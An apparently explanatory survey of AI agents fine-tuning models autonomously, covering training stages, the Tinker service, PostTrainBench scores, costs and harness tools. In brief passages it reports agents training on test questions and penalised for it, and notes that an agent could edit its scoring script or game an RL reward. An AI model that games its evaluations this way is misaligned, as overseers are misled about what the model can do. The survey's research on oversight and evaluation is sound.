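# How far AI agents can autonomously train and fine-tune models as of 2025–2026

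## Model training and the parts of it an agent can be given

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it produces useful text. For most of the field's history, people gathered the data, wrote the training code, started the jobs on graphics processors (GPUs), watched for faults and decided what to try next. Since about 2025, researchers have been handing parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands, writing code and reading the results. One agent can now fine-tune a small model on a single GPU without help, and teams of agents have run training campaigns that lasted for days. The significance of these results depends on the stage of training and on which decisions people kept for themselves.

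### The stages of training

Each stage of training starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point in training. Anyone who has it can test the model as it was then or resume training from there. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the full sequence for six open models, the largest with 375 billion weights.

Data preparation comes first. Engineers collect web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also remove questions that appear in the tests they plan to use, because a model trained on the answers will get inflated scores. Roughly 10 trillion of the K2 tokens were synthetic, generated by the team's own pipelines. The proportions of the mix matter a lot and are hard to check with little compute. The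 K2 Team chose its mix, which was heavy in web text, by predicting test scores at full scale because it did not trust a direct comparison of small trial runs.

Pretraining turns this corpus into a base model. The weights start at random values. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

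L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is low when the model gave a high probability to what came next. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text. The largest K2 model went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so the team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge the finished model will have, but it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes such a model as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

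Many developers then add a middle stage, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually with less data that is more specialised. The K2 team midtrained its model on 1.9 trillion tokens of curated text and extended its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

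Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into a usable assistant. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which training continues on examples of the desired output, typically conversations. The loss is the same as before, except that only the tokens of the assistant's replies count, as *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil-language model, explains. The model therefore learns to write replies rather than to predict what users will type. SFT needs far less data than pretraining. The K2 flagship used 330 billion tokens for SFT, about 2% of its pretraining total, which is still a lot compared with the small experiments agents run.

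Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less memory because it leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 2,560 by 2,560, it has about 6.6 million entries. With a thin side of 16, B and A together have about 82,000, a little over 1% of that. This reduction is a large part of why one GPU is enough to fine-tune a model of a few billion weights.

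Reinforcement learning (RL) needs problems and a way to score attempts, but no example answers. The model produces answers, a reward scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used RL to train five separate copies of its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and used a final round of SFT to repair the merged model's gaps. RL and SFT together took 13.3 days. Most recipes put SFT before RL, so the order of the stages is also a choice. A recipe that works on one model may not work on another. When the team applied its mathematics RL recipe to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

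Evaluation runs alongside all of these stages and helps determine which checkpoint to keep, since the latest is not always the best. The Agaram developers, for example, released step 700 of their second SFT run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its developers discarded an entire continuation because of a data-splitting error. They later restarted from iteration 2,000 of another run because the checkpoints after it showed signs of trouble.

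Test scores are also noisy, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Athanor*, a system in which agents post-train a model. Of 23 promising checkpoints that the agents had scored more than once, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones. The gap was small, averaging 0.4 points across all 23, but many comparisons between recipes are decided by smaller differences. The usual protection is a held-out suite, a second set of questions not used in the selection.

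### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are harnesses. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can post-train small models, describes the cycle that a harness runs. The harness passes the context to the model, executes any tool request in the reply, appends the result to the context and starts again. The tools mostly read and write files, run shell commands, and search the disk or the web. In long sessions the harness also has to compress older material to fit the context window, which can lose details.

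That cycle takes seconds. An agent that trains models runs a much slower cycle around it, in which it proposes a recipe, writes the code, starts the job, waits, reads the score and decides what to try next. Zhou and colleagues formalize this outer loop. A recipe rₜ specifies the data, the training objective and program, the settings, the order of stages and the starting checkpoint. The agent chooses rₜ based on the history of earlier recipes, scores, failures and notes. Running the recipe produces a checkpoint, Mₜ = Exec(rₜ), and evaluating it gives a noisy score for each test. The new checkpoint joins a pool that any later recipe can start from, so the number of possible next moves grows with every experiment.

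The agent has no gradient to show how changing the training recipe would affect the score. It can only try a change, look at the result and keep the change if it seems to help, which the paper calls "stochastic black-box hill climbing". The agent does better than blind search because it knows a great deal about machine learning from its own training, and because it can read the failed answers and reason about why an attempt went wrong.

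Agents that train models spend most of their time waiting for jobs to finish. In the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran with four agents and 32 GPUs, waiting took up 87% of the agents' session time. A median turn of agent work lasted 4 seconds, an RL job 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. To keep the hardware busy, the system ran jobs in the background, let each agent run several experiments at once, and sent each result to the agent as soon as it arrived. GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent's decision less than 1% of the time, so in that set-up the agents would have gained almost nothing by thinking faster, but could have gained a lot by choosing better experiments.

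### One run on one GPU

Before 2025, researchers tested agents mainly on shorter machine-learning tasks. MLE-bench used 75 competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest site, and RE-Bench compared agents with humans on open-ended research-engineering problems. Neither required agents to take a base model through post-training.

Rank and colleagues did ask for that, on a small scale, and published a condensed log of one attempt. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, had to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about 4 billion weights, to do well on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It had ten hours, one H100 GPU, internet access and a working folder containing `evaluate.py`, which scores a model, and `timer.sh`, which prints the time left. The agent was given no training code or training data, and had to leave its best model in a folder named `final_model`.

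The agent first checked the clock and the GPU and scored the untouched base model on 20 questions, which gave 0%. It searched the web for a public dataset of coding exercises and wrote `train.py`, a script for SFT with LoRA that dropped any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. It then made the serious mistake of launching a training run of two passes over 203,178 examples, which could not have finished within the time limit. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the run was 38% done, with nine hours to go, and a command timeout killed it.

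With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and enlarged the batch, and this time training finished. The evaluation script then crashed because the trained model's folder lacked a configuration file. The agent worked out which file was missing and fetched it from the original release, and the model scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, and the agent copied the result into `final_model`. The whole attempt took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. The calls to the agent's model cost $4.62, and the GPU perhaps $25 to $30 at rental prices.

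Some of the gain probably comes from better formatting rather than skill, since base models often fail such tests by answering in the wrong form. The log is still an excellent illustration of the loop, because the agent picked the method, wasted more than half its time, noticed, and recovered without supervision.

### What people hand over and what they keep

Whether that run counts as autonomous depends on which parts of the work one considers. Any training run involves at least six tasks. Someone has to set the goal and, separately, choose the measure of success. For example, "a better coding assistant" is a goal, and a score on HumanEval is one rather narrow measure of it. Someone also has to build the training environment (the machines, software and data supply), supply the recipe, resume the work when a job crashes or a machine disappears, and decide when to stop.

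The table shows who made each decision in the one-GPU run and in Zhou and colleagues' four-agent campaign. The campaign's operator is a person, or an agent acting for one, who oversees it but gives no research advice.

| Decision | One agent, one GPU, 10 hours | Four agents, 32 GPUs, 104 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People: one named model, one named test | People: the highest average for one model over six tasks |
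| Measure of success | People: a fixed scoring script | People: a fixed scoring service and a hidden second suite |
| Training environment | Shared: people supply the machine and basic packages, the agent builds the training pipeline | People: job service, cleaned datasets, starter code that agents may rewrite |
| Recipe | Agent, with test data and other models' weights off limits | Agents, with test data and outside teacher models off limits |
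| Recovery from failures | Agent | Shared: agents fix their own programs, the operator and the system replace lost machines |
| Decision to stop | Shared: the agent may finish early, people set the limit | Shared: agents end single jobs, the operator ends the campaign |

In both cases people set the goal and the measure and left the training recipe to the agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much the same division inside the company. Its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude remains well short of people at choosing goals. Another reason to keep the measure under human control, however capable the agent is, is that an agent that can edit its own scoring script can raise the score without improving the model.

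During the four-agent campaign, the computing platform took back three of the four machines, at hours 46, 70 and 94. Each time, the session resumed on a new machine from a stored record, and the total loss was 23 GPU-hours of work. Credit for this good recovery belongs mostly to the people who built the system. The agents handled errors in their own programs, which caused most of the 26 failures among 500 jobs.

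Stopping a training run is also a different decision at different scales. Ending a bad job after an hour is routine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates "direction-setting" (choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run) from "authorization" (approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive pretraining run, scaling up an experiment or deploying a model). The report interprets the public evidence as showing that people at the leading companies still make these decisions. A $30 experiment cannot show whether an agent would make them well.

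Several groups have tried to turn such differences into a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. It treats this as a design choice separate from ability, so a weak agent can be given more autonomy than a strong one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates research tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, the agent does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Jiyan He and colleagues (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, use five levels. An agent at level 4 plans and iterates within objectives that people define, and one at level 5 also finds the objectives.

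He's team applied its scale to its own work on a 7-billion-parameter model. Nine contributors rated eleven kinds of task. They placed running and monitoring experiments at level 4, but designing the architecture and learning algorithm at level 2. The ratings are the opinions of the people who did the work, and small differences mean little. Still, they vary enough that a single grade for "AI-run training" would be rather uninformative.

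A more usable definition is that a training run is autonomous to the degree that the agent, rather than a person, makes the six decisions. At the low end, the agent chooses only the recipe, and people fix the goal, measure, environment and time limit. The agent has more autonomy if it also builds its own pipeline and recovers from failures, and still more if it decides when to stop or commit further compute. At the high end, it also sets the goal and the measure. Autonomy in this sense is independent of the size of the run. The lone agent with one GPU was responsible for more of the environment and recovery than the four agents with 32 GPUs were.

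## Starting training jobs through managed services

The agent that trained Gemma-3-4B had its own H100 GPU. A coding agent on an ordinary laptop can instead use a managed training service, which runs the job on the service's GPUs in response to simple API calls. The main example is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025. Tinker launched as a free private beta in October 2025 (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*) and opened to everyone on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The company built Tinker for human researchers, but it also suits agents because the user only has to supply a Python script.

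### The division of work on Tinker

According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the user supplies the data or RL environment, loss function, settings and evaluations, and writes a training loop that runs on a machine without a GPU. The company allocates the GPUs, splits the model across them and handles hardware failures. Switching from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 397-billion-parameter one requires changing a single string in the script.

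According to the product page for Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, if a GPU fails during a request, the service restores the training state on healthy machines and retries while the user's script waits. In the four-agent campaign described above, people had to build that kind of recovery themselves.

Tinker offers only LoRA fine-tuning of the open models on its list, so an agent cannot use it to pretrain a model from scratch. This restriction helps keep the service cheap. Moritz and Griggs, who built an open version of Tinker's server software, point out that thousands of users can share one copy of a base model if each has only a small adapter. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially RL.

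### A training loop, line by line

The script below fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model and then sends it a question. The agent must already have prepared `batches` (the training examples), `question` and `settings`.

```python
import tinker
from tinker import types

service = tinker.ServiceClient()
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", rank=32)

for batch in batches:
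    grads = trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    update = trainer.optim_step(types.AdamParams(learning_rate=2e-4))
    grads.result()
    update.result()

trainer.save_state(name="final").result()
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client(name="final")
reply = sampler.sample(prompt=question, sampling_params=settings, num_samples=1).result()
```

`ServiceClient` connects to Tinker using a key stored on the user's machine. The next line selects the base model and attaches new LoRA matrices of rank 32.

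Inside the loop, `forward_backward` sends a batch to the service, which computes the gradient, the direction in which each trainable weight should move to lower the loss. The weights don't change until `optim_step` updates them, with a step size set by `learning_rate`. Both calls immediately return a handle, and `result()` waits for the output. The script submits both requests before waiting for either result so that the GPU doesn't sit idle between them.

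`save_state` stores a checkpoint, and the last two lines take a snapshot of the new weights and generate a reply from it.

Most of the thought goes into `batches`. Each example is a list of tokens with a weight wₜ for each one, usually 0 for the user's prompt and 1 for the desired reply. The loss is then

L = −(Σₜ wₜ log pₜ) / (Σₜ wₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Setting the prompt's weights to 0, which engineers call masking, is how the rule from SFT that only the reply counts gets into the code.

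RL uses the same calls in a different order. The script samples several answers to each problem, scores them with the user's reward function, and passes the answers and scores to `forward_backward` with an RL loss. After `optim_step`, it has to take a new snapshot of the weights for the next round of sampling. Otherwise, it will keep sampling from the old weights without an error message.

The service will also train on bad data without flagging it. The tutorial in Thinking Machines' *Training and Sampling* teaches a model Pig Latin from seven phrases that are inconsistent. "Split" becomes "plit-say", with one consonant moved, while "space" becomes "ace-spay", with two. All three outputs the tutorial prints for "coffee break" are wrong. The company warns that the example only demonstrates the calls, but an agent can make the same kind of mistake with 30,000 examples and be much less likely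 to notice.

### Other services and open versions

Other groups have copied the interface. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced in February that SkyRL, an open-source training library, could run any Tinker script unchanged on the user's own GPUs. They argue for a common standard because code for a new training method normally works only in its author's framework, and porting it takes days or weeks. The cloud company Together AI also describes its training library as compatible with Tinker in its *Client SDK Overview*, and Baseten, another cloud company, has a service with nearly identical calls. An agent that has learned the Tinker calls can therefore use them in several places.

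*OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) takes the idea of RL as a service from Tinker but uses a different interface, in which a client submits whole jobs to a scheduler that assigns the GPUs. Zhu and You checked that scores rose during training on tasks such as mathematics and the board game gomoku, but they did not test whether an agent could run the system.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent gives the agent ready-made tools instead of a programming library. According to the company's *RL Training*, the agent can list the available RL environments, select one, edit its configuration, start and stop a run, check on it and fetch the results, each with a single command. The tools use Tinker for training and a second program, Atropos, to collect the scored answers. Before training begins, a cheap trial of about 144 answers from three existing models shows whether the environment and its scoring work.

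This setup makes starting a job very easy but removes many choices. The agent can change the batch size and the number of answers per problem, but the learning rate, LoRA rank, maximum answer length and number of steps (2,500) are fixed. It can check a run's status only once every 30 minutes, so it may be slow to notice a problem. Its main freedom is writing a new environment, including the reward.

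Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, demonstrated another approach in *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (December 2025). A user asks Claude Code in one sentence to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on a set of programming problems. Claude checks the format of the data, picks the cheapest suitable GPU, writes the script and presents an estimate of 20 minutes and $0.30. It submits the job only after the user approves. The post gives no test score for the finished model, so it is evidence that Claude can get a training job to run, but not that the training improved the model. The post is also inconsistent about model size, listing support for up to 70 billion weights near the top but calling the tool unsuitable for 7 billion or more further down.

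### Instruction files for agents

Claude did this using a skill, a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs it. Skills are useful here because these services change quickly and are newer than much of models' training data. For example, the model in the Pig Latin tutorial has been unavailable on Tinker since 12 June 2026, so an agent would have to choose a different model to run the tutorial's code.

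Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook*, a collection of example scripts, comes with two skills for Claude Code, one for running experiments and the other for debugging. SkillsMP's *Tinker Research*, a copy of the first, instructs the agent to set up the evaluation before training anything, turn three to five training examples back into text and read them, and try a tiny run before a full one. The agent should also watch the first five to ten steps closely and, in RL, read the model's answers to check whether it is gaming the reward.

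The skill also covers problems that an outsider would be unlikely to expect. For example, some models can answer either directly or after visible reasoning, and each mode needs its own conversation format. Using the wrong format ruins the training without causing an error.

All this is sensible, but it is only text, and the agent can ignore it. Skills also go out of date. For example, one third-party skill on SkillsMP, a site that collects skills, estimates the cost of a Tinker job from a price list dated 5 January 2026.

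### What a small job costs

That skill's formula for training cost is still right. It multiplies the number of tokens in the data by the number of passes and by the price per token. In late 2026 Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens for training, $0.60 for generating text and $0.195 for reading prompts.

The Gemma agent's last run used 30,000 examples. If they averaged 400 tokens each, one pass on Qwen3-8B would use 12 million tokens and cost $5.28. Testing the result on HumanEval's 164 problems would add a few cents. The same job would cost $384 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the most expensive model on the list, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

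RL costs more because the model generates its own training data. The example settings in the Tinker skill are 128 problems per step, 16 answers per problem and at most 256 tokens per answer. The table assumes 100-token prompts and answers of the maximum length.

| Job on Qwen3-8B | Tokens trained on | Tokens generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 30,000 examples, one pass | 12 million | none | $5 |
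| SFT, 203,178 examples, two passes | 163 million | none | $72 |
| RL, 100 steps, 256-token answers | 73 million | 52 million | $68 |
| RL, 100 steps, 4,000-token answers | 840 million | 819 million | $865 |

The second row shows what the run that the Gemma agent could not fit into its ten hours would cost at Tinker's prices. On a managed service, the run would probably have finished, and the user would have paid for it. Time limits and spending limits therefore catch different errors, and an agent that can spend money needs a spending limit. Long answers are the other obvious way to overspend.

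These figures leave out the agent's own model calls, which can be the larger part of the bill. In *LLMZero* (2026), a study of automated RL tuning, an agent with eight skills ran whole jobs on a research cluster. Its calls to Claude Opus 4.6 cost between $635 and $1,146 per task because it had to carry its full conversation history through every job. The expense limited it to six to nine training rounds, compared with a budget of 16 for the study's main method.

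### How often agents succeed

People have fine-tuned models successfully with Tinker. According to Tinker's product page, the search company Exa raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of multi-step factual questions from 50.0% to 83.9%. There is less evidence that agents can do the same, and nobody appears to have published agents' success rate over repeated runs on Tinker.

The closest example is in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026). The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a one-line task description, finds or generates data, trains a model through Tinker, and repeats the process. Each training run takes 10 to 30 minutes. The agent improved the model on all seven tasks that used Tinker. The biggest gain was on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where Llama-3.2-3B went from 5.3% to 72.6% over 11 rounds. But the base model had failed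 mostly because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and learning the format alone raised its score to 61.3%. Qwen3-8B, which already answered in that format, went from 91.7% to 93.3% in 13 rounds.

Seven out of seven is encouraging, but each is a single result, and the agent picked its best round using the same questions that produced the final score. The harness also contained a lot of human advice, such as to rework the data when the score is below 80% and to adjust the settings when it is between 80% and 95%.

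In *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, Ding and Zhan (2026) measured agents' success rates on a service they built for the purpose. They gave four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, requests written as if by customers, such as a request for a model that sorts bank queries by topic. The agents had to plan the work, train a model with 8 to 70 billion weights, evaluate it and hand it over with the proper documents. A model counted as having learned only if it beat its base model on held-out questions by at least 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task, and by more than chance would explain.

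All 38 deliveries passed that test, but the service rejected 31 of them. In 30, the model description did not fit the required format, and in 29, the cost report was faulty. Giving the agents the correct training configuration did not help, since the service still rejected 22 of 24. The agents failed to follow documented rules, which a better harness could probably fix. The perfect training score should also be treated with some caution, because the tasks could be passed despite training mistakes. When the researchers deliberately made a well-known masking mistake, the model still passed.

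The agents did worse on a request that Ding and Zhan later excluded because even their own reference configuration could not meet it. One agent spent $10.98 retraining the model 15 times and got no improvement over the base model, although the training signals looked healthy throughout.

### Data, reward and evaluation

As that last case illustrates, managed services take over most of the training environment and part of the recovery from failures, two of the six decisions in the definition of autonomy above. In that sense, an agent on Tinker is less autonomous than the lone agent with its own GPU. Some test designers deliberately narrow the job further. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents choose the data, the starting checkpoint and a few settings within a fixed range, but the rest of the pipeline is frozen.

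When a managed service handles the infrastructure, the remaining errors tend to be ones that don't stop the job. Ding and Zhan built a test in which correct masking raised accuracy by 45 points and omitting it lowered accuracy by 49. The agents masked correctly when the request was clear, but when it was vague, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini left out masking in all five attempts, and every run finished normally. Two human engineers working with a coding assistant made one such error in five attempts. The newer agents did not take this test and may well do better.

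The researchers also deliberately corrupted training data to see what an operator would notice. Systematically swapping the labels cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 33% to 4%, whereas correct training would have raised it to 78%. An automatic monitor that compared the training loss with the loss on 64 clean examples caught 11 of 12 such runs across four models, typically at step 250 of 300. With randomly wrong labels, 11 of 12 runs taught the model nothing useful, and the monitor missed all 11. Only a test on held-out questions revealed these failures, and on a service like Tinker the agent or its user has to run that test.

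## Fine-tuning a small model for a single test

The Gemma run described earlier was one attempt at one of the 28 tasks in PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026. Several groups have since used or adapted the benchmark, including OpenAI, which reports its own models' results on a shortened version. Only the score of the model the agent submits counts, so a training run that finishes normally but doesn't improve the model gains no points.

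### The task and its rules

Each task pairs one of four base models with one of seven tests. The base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. As in the Gemma run, the agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU, internet access and a scoring script, but no starter code or training data. The prompt also includes an instruction never to ask the user for feedback.

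The agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, alter the scoring script, or fine-tune any model except the one supplied. After each run, a second AI agent checks the code for violations. If it finds one, the run receives the base model's score. Several agents received this penalty for training on test questions.

Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 tasks, or 84 runs per agent. One pass through all the tasks costs up to $840 in GPU rental. The agent's own model calls add from under $35 to about $910, depending on the model.

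The agents had complete freedom but behaved rather alike. All of them relied on SFT, and only Claude models tried RL, always as a second stage after SFT. Many agents stopped well before the deadline, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically finishing within two or three hours. When the researchers varied the time limit, one hour was enough to reach an average of 10% to 12%, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours.

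### How the average is computed

The headline score is a weighted average over the seven tests. For test i, let sᵢ be the agent's mean score across the four base models, bᵢ the mean score of the untrained base models, and rᵢ that of the official instruct releases. Then

score = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ, where wᵢ = [1 / (rᵢ − bᵢ)] / Σⱼ [1 / (rⱼ − bⱼ)].

A test therefore gets a large weight if the official releases improved little over the base models on it. One percentage point on AIME, a mathematics competition, counts three times as much as one on BFCL, a function-calling test.

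The formula has a convenient consequence. Going all the way from the base level to the official level adds the same amount on every test, about 6.2 points, so the score can also be written as

score ≈ 7.5 + 6.2 × Σᵢ (sᵢ − bᵢ) / (rᵢ − bᵢ).

The untrained base models average 7.5, and the official releases average 51.1. Each fraction is the share of the gap between them that the agent closed on one of the seven tests.

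The table shows the March results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent at the time. The fifth column is for base models that had no further training but were given a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

| Test | Content | Weight | Base model | Base model, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
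| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
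| Weighted average | | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base average, but more than half of the 15.7-point gain came from two tests, BFCL (5.6 points) and GPQA (3.8 points). Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, and the base models scored below that because they often failed to give an answer in the required form. The GPQA gain could therefore have come entirely from learning to pick a letter every time.

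Outside function calling, ten hours of autonomous training achieved about as much as putting some examples in the prompt. The six tests other than BFCL contribute 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's average and 18.0 points to that of the few-shot base models. No other agent in the March results did noticeably better on those six. The agents had a slightly harder job, since their models had to answer most tests without examples. Even so, the March scores don't seem to show the "broad post-training competence" that Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, says the average reflects.

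### The 89% result

In the best-known result from PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official instruct version. But the same agent averaged only 30.8% on BFCL and 19.7% on PostTrainBench as a whole.

Most of the difference comes from selection. The 89% is the best result from runs that varied widely, while the average includes every run that failed or was penalised by the judge. Even Opus 4.6, whose BFCL scores were much steadier, had a standard deviation of 17.8 points on that test. The best run shows that an agent can sometimes do this, but the average is a better guide to what a user would get from a single attempt.

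The test is also well suited to quick, narrow fine-tuning. The model receives a request and the description of a function, and must write one call with exactly the right arguments. For example, given a function `get_weather(city, unit)` and a question about the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, it should write `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")`. A base model of this size can already find "Oslo" in the question, but it must be trained to write the call and then stop. Public datasets have plenty of examples for this.

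Rank and colleagues report two other wins over official releases. An agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. This win is more surprising because Hugging Face had trained its model for tool use. On GPQA, an agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31% for the official release, but this is weak evidence. The test has 448 questions, so the difference is about nine answers, and picking the best of many runs could easily produce it by chance.

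### Easy and hard targets

A clear score doesn't guarantee that agents will do well. They do well on BFCL, which has a clear score, but they have made almost no progress on AIME, even though its answers are whole numbers that a program can check unambiguously.

More recent agents have the same difficulty. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 35 billion weights that was trained to do post-training. It was tested on OpenAI's shortened benchmark, which uses three base models, four tests and a five-hour limit, and measures the share of the gap closed. The agent closed 95% of the gap on BFCL, 69% on GSM8K, 49% on HumanEval and none on AIME.

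The main reason is probably that the first gains on any test come from fixing the format of the answers, which helps little on AIME. Gao and colleagues found that successful runs typically began by correcting the training and output format. A common fault involves the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it has finished. If the agent trains a small LoRA adapter but leaves the base model's setting for this token unchanged, the trained model may answer correctly and then keep writing. Fixing this can raise the score a lot on GSM8K, where the base model can often solve the problem, but on AIME the base model still gets the answer wrong even when it stops in the right place.

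AIME also gives the agent very little information. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, and the base models solved about 0.5 of them on average. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, so an agent can hardly tell whether a gain came from a better recipe or from luck. The official releases solve about nine problems. Small models usually reach that level by reasoning at length before they answer, which makes RL far more expensive, as the cost estimates for Tinker showed.

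Arena-Hard is difficult in another way. GPT-5-mini compares the trained model's creative writing with that of Qwen3-1.7B, so there is no fixed format to learn or correct answer to check. According to Gao and colleagues, large gains on this test often depend on distillation, or training the small model on a stronger model's answers. The rules permit this if the stronger model runs locally. In their tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used distillation, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used it in 10 of 28 runs, mostly on Arena-Hard and HealthBench. The difficulty of a target therefore depends partly on whether the agent thinks to use distillation. Gao and colleagues call the method relatively simple and are wary of the boost it gives.

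A test is easy to train for when it has an exact format, there is plenty of public training data and, most importantly, the base model already has most of the required ability. A clear score helps the agent only if the model succeeds often enough for the score to change.

### Better tools for the agent

The harness made a large difference in some of the March results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, which is close to the base level. But Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code. If a general coding harness can matter this much, one designed for training might help further.

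Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, built such a set of tools in June. It consists of written workflows, rules and scripts for four parts of the job:

- **Data:** The agent must read the scoring script and conversation template before it decides on a format for the examples. It then checks the finished dataset for duplicates, corrupted text and leaked test questions. If the check fails, the agent either rebuilds the dataset or picks a new source.
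- **Training:** All runs go through one existing library, LlamaFactory. SFT must change all the weights, and a short trial comes before any full run. The agent may use RL only if recent results support it.
- **Evaluation:** After scoring a checkpoint, the agent reads 15 random answers and classifies the main failures as problems of data, training or answer format.
- **Planning and logging:** Each round begins with a stated objective and a criterion for success, and ends with an entry in a permanent log.

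With these tools, GPT-5.4's score in Codex CLI rose from 23.21 to 26.94. In OpenCode, its score rose from 19.71 to 23.35, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.13 to 19.58. The runs used an H20 GPU, which trains models more slowly than an H100, so these scores are best compared with Yu and colleagues' own runs without the tools.

A gain of 3.7 points is not much larger than the noise, since GPT-5.4's average had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the March experiments. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive, as the tools raised 10 of 12 scores across three combinations of model and harness and four base models. Both declines were on Gemma-3-4B with GPT-5.4 as the agent.

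Yu and colleagues also removed one group of tools at a time, using only Qwen3-4B. The agent scored 32.6 with all the tools and 26.7 with none. It scored 29.1 without the data tools, 24.1 without planning and logging, 24.0 without evaluation, and 20.2 without training. Removing any group except the data tools therefore led to a lower score than removing all of them. The tools may depend on one another, or seven runs per setting may be too few for a reliable comparison.

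Counts of the agents' actions are easier to interpret. With the full set of tools, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed. That rose to 22.8% without the evaluation tools and 19.6% without planning and logging, because the agent lost track of which checkpoint to test. So a fair part of the benefit seems to come from ordinary bookkeeping. The tools also reduce the agent's autonomy as defined above, since people chose the training library and some of the recipe.

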